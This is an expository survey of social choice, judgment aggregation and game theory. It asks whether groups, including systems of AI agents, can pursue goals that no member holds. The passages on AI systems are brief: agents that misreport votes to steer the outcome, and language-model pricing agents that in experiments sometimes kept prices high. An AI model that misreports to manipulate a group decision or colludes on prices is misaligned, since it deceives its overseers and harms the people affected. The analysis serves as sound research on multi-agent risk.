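Voting on each premise separately can also block an outcome that every member wants. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a court that must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither, so two of the three want a retrial but neither ground has a majority. If there were a third possible ground and each judge found a different one, all three would want a retrial, but premise voting would still deny it.

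A group that votes only on the conclusion can never do something that all its members reject, but it has no collective view on the premises. The three agents would turn down night deliveries without being able to say, as a group, whether the problem was need, usefulness or cost. That is tolerable for a single decision but awkward for a group that has to explain its decisions or apply the same reasons to later ones.

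Premise voting is one example of a more general method called fixed priority. The group votes on its questions in a set order and overrides the vote whenever earlier answers have already settled the question. If the agents vote on the three premises first, they approve night deliveries and end up with a set of views that no member holds. If they vote on the decision first, they reject night deliveries, then accept that shops run short and that the deliveries would help. They must then deny that the chain can afford the deliveries, even though a majority believes it can, which leaves the group with exactly the invoice agent's views. With the same votes, the order of the questions alone determines whether the group adopts a position that one member holds in full or one that no member holds.

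Often nobody chooses the order in which a group votes on related questions. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier votes bear on the answer, whatever its members think about the cuts. A group of AI agents that keeps its past decisions in a shared file and treats them as binding would be in the same position. As the file grows, it could contain more conclusions that no current member would vote for.

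Distance-based rules consider all the questions together and select the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the members' answers overall. In the night delivery case, adopting any one agent's answers gives four disagreements, two with each of the other agents. Accepting everything gives six, because each agent rejects one premise and the conclusion. The rule therefore rejects night deliveries, but it needs a tie-break to choose among the three agents' sets of answers.

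Whether this works as a safeguard depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose the questionnaire asks about each premise in four equivalent ways and counts each answer separately. Adopting one agent's answers now gives sixteen disagreements, while accepting everything gives only fifteen, so the group starts night deliveries against everyone's wishes. Even with sensible questions, the set of answers with the fewest disagreements may not match any agent's. For example, if three agents each reject a different one of three unrelated proposals, that set accepts all three.

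*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) covers these rules for designers of multi-agent systems. It also covers a "median rule", which selects the consistent set of answers with the most total support. For yes-or-no questions, this is the same as minimising the number of disagreements, so the two preceding paragraphs also apply to the median rule.

List and Pettit discuss other ways to make a group's positions less likely to depart from its members' positions. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, majority voting gives the group the same views as the person in the middle. If one member has the final say, the group has that member's views. The group can also require a very large majority. With four questions, requiring more than three quarters of the members to agree guarantees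 consistency, which for three agents means all of them must agree. They would agree only that night deliveries should not start, and would leave the premises undecided.

### Estimates as well as verdicts

Groups also have to agree on quantities, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the theory to them. It begins with an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, the middle one when all are put in order, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Taking the median can therefore work very well for a single quantity.

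With several connected quantities it can fail as majority voting does. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a total of 2,900 billion euros. But the first two figures multiply to 2,756 billion. Taking averages produces an inconsistency too. (This median works one question at a time, so it is a different rule from the one in Slavkovik's course.)

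The first new theorem extends the problem beyond medians and averages to any rule, whenever the questions include a clash that involves more than two of them at once. No rule can then accept all consistent inputs, always give a consistent output, treat members alike and satisfy three further conditions. Pairwise neutrality means that when the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, the rule favours neither for its content. Issuewise independence is the familiar requirement that the group's estimate of each quantity depends only on the members' estimates of that quantity. Reinforcement monotonicity requires that the group's estimates stay the same if one more member comes to agree with all of them. In symbols, if J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ), then replacing any Jᵢ with J leaves the result at J. Averaging violates this condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15,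 but it rises when someone who said 10 changes their answer to 15.

Dietrich and List then show why a group might want to keep the last two conditions. Any rule that accepts all consistent inputs but lacks either condition gives some member a chance to pull the group's answer towards its own by misreporting, so no rule can prevent such manipulation and still meet the other four conditions. Premise voting can be manipulated in this way. The invoice agent, who thinks that night deliveries are too expensive, could pretend to believe that shops rarely run short. That premise would then fail by two votes to one, and the deliveries would never start. A group goal that all members oppose can therefore be fragile, since it lasts only while they vote sincerely or don't foresee the result.

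The remaining theorems concern accuracy. Suppose members judge independently and are equally reliable, and each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. Then the median becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Inconsistencies also become less likely, because true judgments are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic, since members may have talked to one another or relied on the same misleading evidence. A more realistic version treats such shared influences as part of the situation and assumes only that members tend to be competent. Larger groups are still more reliable in this version, but their reliability normally levels off short of certainty.

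To restore consistency, Dietrich and List suggest two methods. One is to use the median only when the members line up, so that of any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every quantity. Some member is then in the middle on everything, and the group adopts that member's estimates in full. The other is to take medians for the basic quantities and calculate the rest, which is premise voting with numbers. In the example of the three experts, this happens to reproduce one expert's estimates exactly. It needn't do so. Suppose three agents estimate the weekly cost of deliveries by multiplying the number of trips, the kilometres per trip and the cost per kilometre:

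| | Trips | Kilometres per trip | Cost per kilometre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 20 | €1 | €4,000 |
| Agent B | 200 | 10 | €2 | €4,000 |
| Agent C | 100 | 20 | €2 | €4,000 |
| Group | 200 | 20 | €2 | €8,000 |

All three agents agree on the total, and the group arrives at twice that figure.

### Is the group's view its own?

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2008), List and Pettit argue from these results that a rational group's view on a proposition can't in general depend only on what its members think about that proposition. It has to depend on their views across many propositions together. In the vote on night deliveries, for example, the outcome depends on why the three agents oppose them. If all three did so because shops never run short, the group would reject night deliveries, but if their reasons differed, it could start them.

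In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit go on to claim that a group's attitudes are autonomous, meaning that they can't easily be reduced to the members' attitudes. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, sets out the argument in steps. No fixed rule except dictatorship guarantees that a group's intentions will be both consistent and responsive to reasons. Yet people successfully describe courts and companies as rational agents with intentions, so some of those intentions must come from something other than a fixed rule. List and Pettit's model for this is a group that takes a straw vote, notices that the result conflicts with its earlier commitments and then discusses which of them to revise.

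Flanagan objects that the argument must also assume that observers can identify a group's intention without knowing a rule that produced it. They can do this for a person, who can report an intention directly, but a group has no such access to its own mind. If the only way to find out what a court intends is to count its judges' votes by some rule, then every group intention anyone has identified came from a rule. The theorems would then support the conclusion that groups are not fully rational instead. Pettit would presumably answer that a group can state its intentions through its authorised voice, though someone still has to decide what that voice will say.

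Individualists reply more simply that the members, or whoever set up the group, chose the voting procedure, and the result follows from the votes by arithmetic. The night delivery case therefore doesn't require a fourth mind. List and Pettit can accept all of this, since they too hold that the members' contributions fix the group's attitudes. The remaining dispute is whether "autonomous" is a good word for a view that follows from the members' votes but matches none of their opinions.

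The reply does not change the fact that no member wanted night deliveries, even though the members' votes and the rule fully explain why the group started them. Choosing a rule is also different from choosing its results. The three agents might have had excellent reasons to adopt premise voting and no idea that it would one day lead to night deliveries. But if they can repeal the decision as soon as they see it, the group's goal is much less independent than if the rule binds them to carry it out.

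### AI systems that vote

Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one use of their theory. Not every such system is at risk. A common design asks a language model the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer, which is always one that some run gave. The dilemma can't arise here because, with only one question, there are no votes on premises that could conflict with the vote on a conclusion.

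A committee of AI reviewers is a closer match. Suppose three agents check a proposed change to a program, voting separately on whether it is secure, correct and fast enough, and the system approves the change if a majority says yes to each question. Each reviewer could want to block the change over a different flaw, and the system would still approve it because each is outvoted two to one. This is more likely if the reviewers have different specialisms, because each may be the only one to spot the flaw in its own area. When the other two outvote the security specialist on security, the system follows the less reliable judgment, and voting on premises no longer improves accuracy. Copies of one model with the same instructions would disagree less often, but they would also be more likely to miss the same flaw.

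A lead agent that hears its helpers' opinions and then decides for itself is closer to a dictatorship, and the group's position will be one that the lead agent holds. Agents that talk until they agree are harder to classify. Slavkovik observed in 2016 that people usually prefer talking things over to aggregating their opinions, and that artificial agents could not yet talk things over in this way. Language models can, and their conversation may change opinions that are assumed to be fixed in the theorems. Agents that trade or react to one another's actions may never answer a common set of questions.

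In List and Pettit's model, committee members have a view on every question, including the final one, but a software system need not require this of its agents. A program could collect agents' votes on hundreds of narrow factual matters and derive a course of action from those votes without asking any agent about it. No agent would have rejected that course of action, because none would have considered it. If whoever wrote the program had not foreseen it either, and the system kept pursuing it as circumstances changed, the system would have an emergent goal in the strong sense.

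## What theorems on combining preferences allow a group to want

In the vote on night deliveries, the group combined its members' beliefs. A group can also combine its members' preferences, and economists have proved theorems about what group preferences can result. Some of these theorems would rule out emergent goals if their assumptions held.

Combining members' coherent rankings doesn't always produce a coherent ranking for the group. Suppose one pharmacy agent ranks three wholesalers in the order Alder, Birch, Cedar. Another ranks them Birch, Cedar, Alder, and a third ranks them Cedar, Alder, Birch. By two votes to one, the group prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Alder, so whichever wholesaler it picks, it prefers another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every combination of members'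 rankings into a coherent group ranking if the rule respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options only by how the members rank those two, and lets no member dictate the result.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings leave out how strongly each member wants something. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used this information to reach a much more definite result. His result relies on utility functions, numerical scales of how much an agent wants each outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to infer such a scale from the risks an agent would take. Someone who is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut values the strawberry halfway between the other two. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option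 with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition, which in its full form has two parts. If every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the members' utility functions and u₀ for the group's. Then there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

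u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant makes no difference to what the group chooses, so its preferences are a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

The proof starts from the requirement that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's expected utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to decide between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and also the group's. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages. The weights are positive because the group has to side with any member who has a preference when all the others are indifferent.

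Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show why a group must add up its members' preferences. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives both of them their favourite fruit on heads and coconuts on tails. A second toss gives only Ann her favourite on heads and only Bob his on tails, and the other person gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting their favourite under either toss, so both are indifferent between the two, and the group must be too. If the group assigns zero value to both people getting coconuts, then the value it assigns to pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

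This means the group can't value Ann and Bob succeeding together unless one of them does. It can't care about equality for its own sake either. Some philosophers consider this a reason to apply the Pareto condition only to outcomes that are certain and not to gambles, which would let a group have such goals. The theorem also rules out a group preference for Alder if no agent cares which wholesaler supplies the shops, because every agent, and therefore the group, would be indifferent between two orders that differ only in the supplier. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, no group has an emergent goal in the strong sense.

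A group can still rank the options in an order that none of its members shares. Suppose two members value three outcomes as follows, and the group gives both members equal weight.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The group ranks B first, although member 1 prefers A and member 2 prefers C. B is a compromise acceptable to both because, as the last row shows, each member prefers it to an even chance of A or C. If B were worth only 4 to each of them, both would prefer the even chance, and no positive weights could put B first.

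The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In this example, B ranks first as long as member 1 has between 40% and 60% of the total weight. Even "equal weight" depends on how the two members' scales are matched, because doubling all of member 1's numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight. Harsanyi's version also covers only one fixed set of member preferences, so the weights could change whenever an agent is replaced by one that wants something else. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) proves that the weights must stay the same if the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how much the members value those two.

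### Groups that want the opposite

Harsanyi's 1955 paper used only the indifference version of the Pareto condition, which requires the group to be indifferent wherever all its members are. The group's utility is still a weighted sum, but Mongin explains that the weights can then be positive, negative or zero. If both weights in the example are −1, the group values A, B and C at −10, −12 and −10. It ranks B last and prefers the coin toss to B, although both members prefer B.

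Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, chooses the indifference version so that a group can go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. But this version can leave a group's preferences almost unconstrained. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if the members' preferences are diverse enough, any preference that satisfies expected utility theory is some linear combination of theirs. With three outcomes, two members are enough. For example, a group that values A at 10, C at 5 and B at 0 has the utility function −3.5u₁ − 4u₂ + 45. The indifference version allows these preferences because no two different lotteries over A, B and C leave both members indifferent.

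So the fact that a group's utility is a combination of its members' utilities doesn't show that the group serves them unless the weights are also known to be positive. The indifference version still prevents a group from caring about a detail that makes no difference to any member, such as the name of the supplier.

### Copies of one model

Many groups of AI agents consist of copies of the same language model. If every copy wants the shelves to be full, whichever agent fills them, they all have the same utility function u. Any sum of positive multiples of u is a positive multiple of u, so under the full theorem the group must have the same goal as the copies. Under the indifference version, the weights could also add up to zero or a negative number. The group would then want nothing, or the opposite of what the copies want, but it still couldn't want something unrelated.

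The argument fails if each copy wants its own task to succeed. Their instructions may be identical, but "your task" refers to a different task for each copy. The two members in the table could be copies that share limited computing time. Outcome A gives all of it to copy 1, C gives all of it to copy 2, and B divides it. The group prefers to divide the time, while each copy would rather have it all. With ten copies and equal weights, the group might prefer to abandon one task to help the other nine, against the wishes of the copy responsible for it.

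Using the same model for every agent therefore does not guarantee that the group wants what each agent wants. Engineers would also need to know whether the agents value the same outcomes or only have the same kind of ambition.

### When members disagree about the facts

Even members with the same goals may hold different beliefs, because they have read different files or talked to different people. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses the example of two gentlemen considering a duel to illustrate this problem. Each is 85% sure he would win, and each values winning at 1. Losing is worth −5 to the first man and 0 to the second, who is reckless. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The duel has an expected utility of 0.1 for the first man and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight.

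Now suppose the two men form a group that averages their utilities and probabilities. The group gives each man an even chance of winning. It values a win by the first man at 0.5 and a win by the second at −2, so it values the duel at −0.75 and refuses to fight.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious because the members agree on what to do for conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some hope it will end their backward way of life, and others expect it to bring a little convenience while leaving that way of life intact. Mongin argues that their unanimous preference gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge.

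Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups that combine members' beliefs separately from their values. If such a group accepts any belief that all its members share and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone (a Pareto condition), its beliefs must be those of a single member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. Under the weaker form of the Pareto condition, the group must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one member. Under the stronger form, no such group is possible. There are exceptions when the members' beliefs or utilities are mathematically related in certain ways.

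Most groups whose members disagree about the facts must therefore sometimes override a unanimous preference, follow one member or stop behaving like a single expected-utility maximiser. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler let the group override some unanimous preferences. They apply the Pareto condition only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities, and show that the group's utilities and beliefs are then both weighted sums of the members'. Such a group can refuse a duel that all its members want, but it has no basic aims beyond theirs.

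Dietrich found that averaging beliefs also causes trouble when news arrives. After each member revises its probabilities, their average usually differs from what the group should have got by revising its earlier average. The group may then abandon its plans for no good reason, which an observer could mistake for a change of goal. A geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them and then rescales the result, avoids this problem.

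Agreement about probabilities can mislead a group too. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball in private and then put it back. Both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must therefore have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other's was black, so the total is two. A group that pooled its members' knowledge would bet against both of them and win. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses such cases under the name "complementary ignorance". In these cases, a group can seem to want something its members reject when it only knows more than they do.

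### Weights that shift over time

A group can also respect unanimous preferences by letting each member bet on its own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

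Before anyone sees the cake, both would agree to give Alice all of it if it is red and Bob all of it if it is green. Each expects a utility of 27 from this agreement, compared with 20 from sharing the cake equally. But a robot that always maximised the same weighted sum of their utilities could not carry out the agreement. With equal weights, for example, it would cut the cake in half whatever its colour, because sharing gives a total utility of 40 and giving one person the whole cake gives only 30.

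Critch proved that the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob accepted the arrangement because he expected the weights to shift in his favour. After three independent observations of this kind, the weights would be 729 to 1, and the robot would serve Alice almost exclusively. Someone who examined it only at that point might conclude that its builders had designed it for her, although it began as an even compromise.

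This avoids Mongin's impossibility result because the robot has no single set of beliefs. It judges what is good for Alice by her beliefs and what is good for Bob by his. If their beliefs are the same, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies. Under Critch's result, a group's priorities can change dramatically, but each one still comes from a member.

### Members with different patience

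Members may also differ in how much they care about the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means a reward loses a tenth of its value for each day of waiting. Pitis describes an agent that combines two objectives, play and work, but the mathematics is the same for a group with two members. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

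| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so the agent plays every day, which is the plan with the lowest value in the table. An observer would conclude from the agent's plans that it wanted to work, but from its behaviour that it wanted to play.

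Pitis proved that fixed weights can't solve this problem in general. If members may have any discount rates and each has some influence, no group can simultaneously maximise expected utility, satisfy the indifference version of the Pareto condition and stick to its plans. To do so, it would need to discount the future at every member's rate at once.

The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on the past, multiplying each one by its own discount factor every day. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is then worth 2.70, while playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. After ten days, the weight on play is only about 0.3% of the weight on work. Over time, a group that works this way comes to favor its most patient member, even if all members started with equal weights and none has changed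 its preferences. Pitis also objects that this gives whoever made the first plan control over everyone later, and proposes letting the influence of old weights fade.

### Members that can't decide

Harsanyi also assumed that each member can compare any two options. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Kurata and Nakamura study members that sometimes can't. Each member has a set of utility functions it considers reasonable, and it prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks that option higher.

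Copies of one model might consider cost and reliability equally legitimate standards but have no view on how to trade one against the other. None of them would then have a preference between a cheap wholesaler and a reliable one. According to an earlier theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, the Pareto condition requires the group to build each of its utility functions from its members' utility functions, but not to use all of the members' functions. The group could use only those that favour low cost and consistently prefer the cheap wholesaler. A group can therefore have a definite preference that none of its members has, even if they all have the same preferences.

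Kurata and Nakamura close this gap by adding a condition. If no member considers an option at least as good as another, the group may not consider it so either. Suppose there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way by every standard. Then if all members have the same set of utility functions, a group that meets both conditions must have that set too, and will be as undecided as they are. In practice, though, the pharmacy agents have to order from someone. If they choose the cheap wholesaler once and then treat that choice as a precedent, the group could acquire a lasting preference on a question its members remain undecided about.

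### Groups that nobody designed

Harsanyi asked how a moral observer should judge what is good for society, and Critch asked what policy two parties should agree on for a machine they will share. In both cases, someone has a reason to respect unanimous preferences. If an engineer connects ten agents without considering what they jointly prefer, nobody is making sure that the system respects the preferences they share. The agents may be unable to discover that they would all prefer a different outcome, or no agent may be able to bring it about alone, as happens in some games and markets. The group may also be too inconsistent to have a utility function.

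Such a group might still come close to satisfying the Pareto condition, for instance if its agents discuss their plans and drop any that everyone dislikes. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that coming close is enough for an approximate version of Harsanyi's result. Suppose that whenever every member likes one option at least as much as another, the group's utility for the first is at most ε below its utility for the second. Then there is a weighted sum of the members' utilities that is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option.

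Suppose full shelves are worth 100 points to the pharmacy group and buying from Alder is worth 4, although no agent cares about Alder. Then ε is 4. The group's independent goal is weak, because the group would leave Alder for any improvement in stock worth more than 4 points. But if the wholesalers are usually about equally good, those 4 points would decide almost every order, and Alder could get nearly all the business. The share of orders alone is therefore a poor measure of how strong the goal is.

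The theorems are also useful when their conclusions don't hold. Suppose investigators establish that every agent would prefer a cheaper wholesaler of the same quality, but the group keeps paying extra for Alder. At least one of Harsanyi's assumptions must then have failed. The agents may disagree about which wholesaler is cheaper, or the group's choices may be too inconsistent to express any preference. If the investigators can rule out these explanations, and nobody assigned the goal, the group has a preference for Alder that none of its agents share.

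## Games and markets that maximise a quantity no participant cares about

Drivers on their way to work each take the quickest route, and no vote or other process combines their preferences about where the traffic should go. Under fairly general conditions, the traffic settles into the pattern that minimises a certain mathematical function, which no driver has any reason to care about. This function is an as-if objective, a quantity that a system's behaviour maximises or minimises although no part of the system represents it. Some markets have as-if objectives too. If these count as goals, groups with goals that none of their members hold are very common.

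### Two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou studied a case in which two roads connect the same two towns. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. Since x is never more than 1, the short road is never slower, and it is faster whenever anyone takes the long one. So everyone takes the short road and spends an hour on it.

The drivers could do better by splitting evenly between the two roads. When a share x of them spend x hours and the rest spend one hour, the average time per driver is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, at 45 minutes. Half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half only 30 minutes, so nobody would be worse off. But the drivers on the long road would see that the other road was quicker and switch to it.

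The drivers' choices instead minimise Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x). Its slope is x − 1, the time on the short road minus the time on the long one, so Φ falls whenever someone switches to the quicker road. It is lowest at x = 1, where the drivers end up. Φ differs from the average time only in its first term, which is x²/2 instead of x². This halved term is the total time drivers would spend on the short road if they joined one at a time and each were delayed only by those already there. Φ leaves out the delay that newcomers cause to others because the drivers ignore it.

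If a higher speed limit cuts the travel time on the long road to 0.6 hours, drivers spread out until the short road also takes 0.6 hours. Φ is now x²/2 + 0.6(1 − x), which is again lowest where the drivers settle.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, proposed a toll that charges each driver for the delay they cause everyone else. On the short road that delay is worth x hours, so the travel time plus the toll comes to 2x hours, and the drivers split evenly between the two roads. With the toll included, Φ becomes x² + (1 − x), the average travel time. The traffic now minimises a quantity that a city planner would want to minimise, although every driver is as selfish as before.

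| | Share of drivers who take the short road | Share that minimises Φ | Share that minimises average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road takes 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long road takes 0.6 hours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Long road takes 1 hour, with a toll on the short road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Larger networks and other games

The same thing happens in networks of any size. In 1952 John Wardrop described the state in which traffic comes to rest: all the routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Beckmann and his co-authors showed that this pattern is the solution to a single minimisation problem, as long as the time on each road rises with the traffic on that road and depends on nothing else. If road r carries traffic fᵣ and takes cᵣ(t) hours when its traffic is t, the function is

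Φ = Σᵣ ∫ cᵣ(t) dt,

where each integral runs from 0 to fᵣ. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, no reviewer of the book recognised how important this was, but planners now use software that forecasts traffic by solving the problem.

Boyce and colleagues explain that the result still holds when roads affect one another, provided that an extra car on one road slows a second road as much as an extra car on the second slows the first. It generally fails if the effects are unequal. For example, drivers on a side road must give way to those on a main road, so an extra car on the main road delays the side road but not the other way round. The traffic may still settle down, but there is usually no function like Φ for it to minimise.

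Robert Rosenthal proved a version for a finite number of players in 1973. Suppose each of the ten pharmacy agents must query one of two databases. The slow one always takes 10 seconds, and the fast one takes as many seconds as it has users. If n agents use the fast one, define Φ as 10 × (10 − n) + (1 + 2 + … + n). When an agent leaves the slow database and becomes the nth user of the fast one, its own wait and Φ both change by n − 10 seconds. Every switch that helps the agent who makes it therefore lowers Φ, and since ten agents can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, the switching has to stop. It stops with nine or ten agents on the fast database and Φ at 55. Their waits then add up to 91 or 100 seconds, compared with 75 if they had split evenly.

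In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the name "potential game" to any game with a function P, called the potential, that tracks every player's incentives in this way. If uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ and a′ᵢ are two of its options, and a₋ᵢ is what the others do, then

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

As Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, puts it, players may have incentives to change course as though they shared one payoff, even when they are in considerable conflict. Two rival chains might each have an agent that sets prices:

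| | Agent B keeps its price high | Agent B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A keeps its price high | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| Agent A cuts its price | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Whatever the other does, an agent gains 1 by cutting its price. The number of agents that have cut their prices is therefore a potential for this game, and it is highest where both agents earn 1 instead of 3. If this were the pair's goal, it would violate the Pareto condition, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule it out. (The calculation is for a single round, and language models that set prices repeatedly in experiments have sometimes kept them high.)

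### Markets as single consumers

Economists often describe a whole country's spending as that of one representative consumer, who receives everyone's income and buys everything they buy. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) give William Gorman's condition for total demand to depend only on prices and total income. Each consumer's purchases of a good, plotted against income, must form a straight line with the same slope as everyone else's. At prices p, consumer i with income mᵢ then buys aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ, where b(p) is the same for everyone. A millionaire and a student would therefore spend an extra €100 in the same way, so moving money from one to the other doesn't change total demand. The representative consumer can then also be used to judge the real consumers' welfare.

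Without it, a group of consistent shoppers may behave in a way that no single consistent shopper would. Suppose two pharmacy agents have €60 each. One always buys 30 boxes of aspirin first and spends the rest on bandages. The other buys 30 boxes of bandages first and spends the rest on aspirin. In the first week aspirin costs €2 a box and bandages cost €1, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

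| | Aspirin | Bandages | Cost that week | Cost at the other week's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 45 | 30 | €120 | €105 |
| Second week | 30 | 45 | €120 | €105 |

Each week the pair spends €120, although it could have bought the other week's basket for €105. A single buyer with stable preferences would not do this, because that would mean preferring each basket to the other.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general the problem is by studying excess demand, which is what people want to buy minus what they already own. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) lists the three properties that a market inherits from textbook consumers. Its excess demand changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero. Debreu proved that any function with these properties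 matches the excess demand of some set of textbook consumers, at all prices above a minimum that can be set as low as one likes. So even if every participant has coherent goals, we can infer almost nothing about whether the market will behave as if it had a coherent goal.

Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require a representative to have the same kind of preferences as the people it represents, as well as matching their purchases. They find that this is possible only under strong restrictions. One is that people's utility is linear, so a tenth loaf of bread is worth as much to them as the first.

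### A market that prefers what everyone dislikes

Sometimes a representative consumer exists whose purchases exactly match the real consumers' total purchases. *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer* (Dow and Werlang, 1986) shows that even then, its utility can rise when every real consumer becomes worse off. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives an example with two consumers who have equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, both need 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12% more. So if the price doubles and incomes rise by 40%, the representative is better off and both real consumers are worse off.

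We find the representative's 12% by raising the price in small steps, each time adding enough income to cover the extra cost of the average purchase. That is too little for whichever consumer buys more of the good. Jerison gives both consumers preferences that make them buy much less of this good once they are worse off than at the start. The average purchase then falls, so the next compensation is smaller, and soon the other consumer is losing too.

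Jerison also proves that a market's direct choices never reveal a preference that everyone in it opposes. Suppose that in situation B the group could buy everything it bought in situation A and still have money left. Then at least one consumer could afford his or her own share of those purchases with money to spare, and that person is better off in B. Such a preference appears only when an observer links many small choices to infer how the market would rank two distant situations.

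The conflicts are also usually small. In an example Jerison published in 1984, less than 0.5% of total income was enough to remove the disagreement. In the later paper's versions of common growth models, the gap stayed below 3.4%. The gap between 75% and 12% required a good that both consumers buy more of when its price rises, which is rare.

In practice, a representative who fits the market today may not fit it after a policy change. Kirman cites a model of a stock market where new limits on buying with borrowed money affect only some traders. The traders' combined behaviour matches one representative before the change and a different one afterwards. Someone who had taken the first representative's preferences to be the market's goal would predict the wrong response. Kirman thinks the whole approach "deserves a decent burial", which may be too harsh for rough forecasting but seems right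 for identifying a market's goal.

### Competition and selection

Traffic keeps its pattern because drivers respond to delays, but a pattern can also persist because competition removes anyone who departs from it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people can also take the lead without changing where the group is going. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcomes of these processes better than particular agents do.

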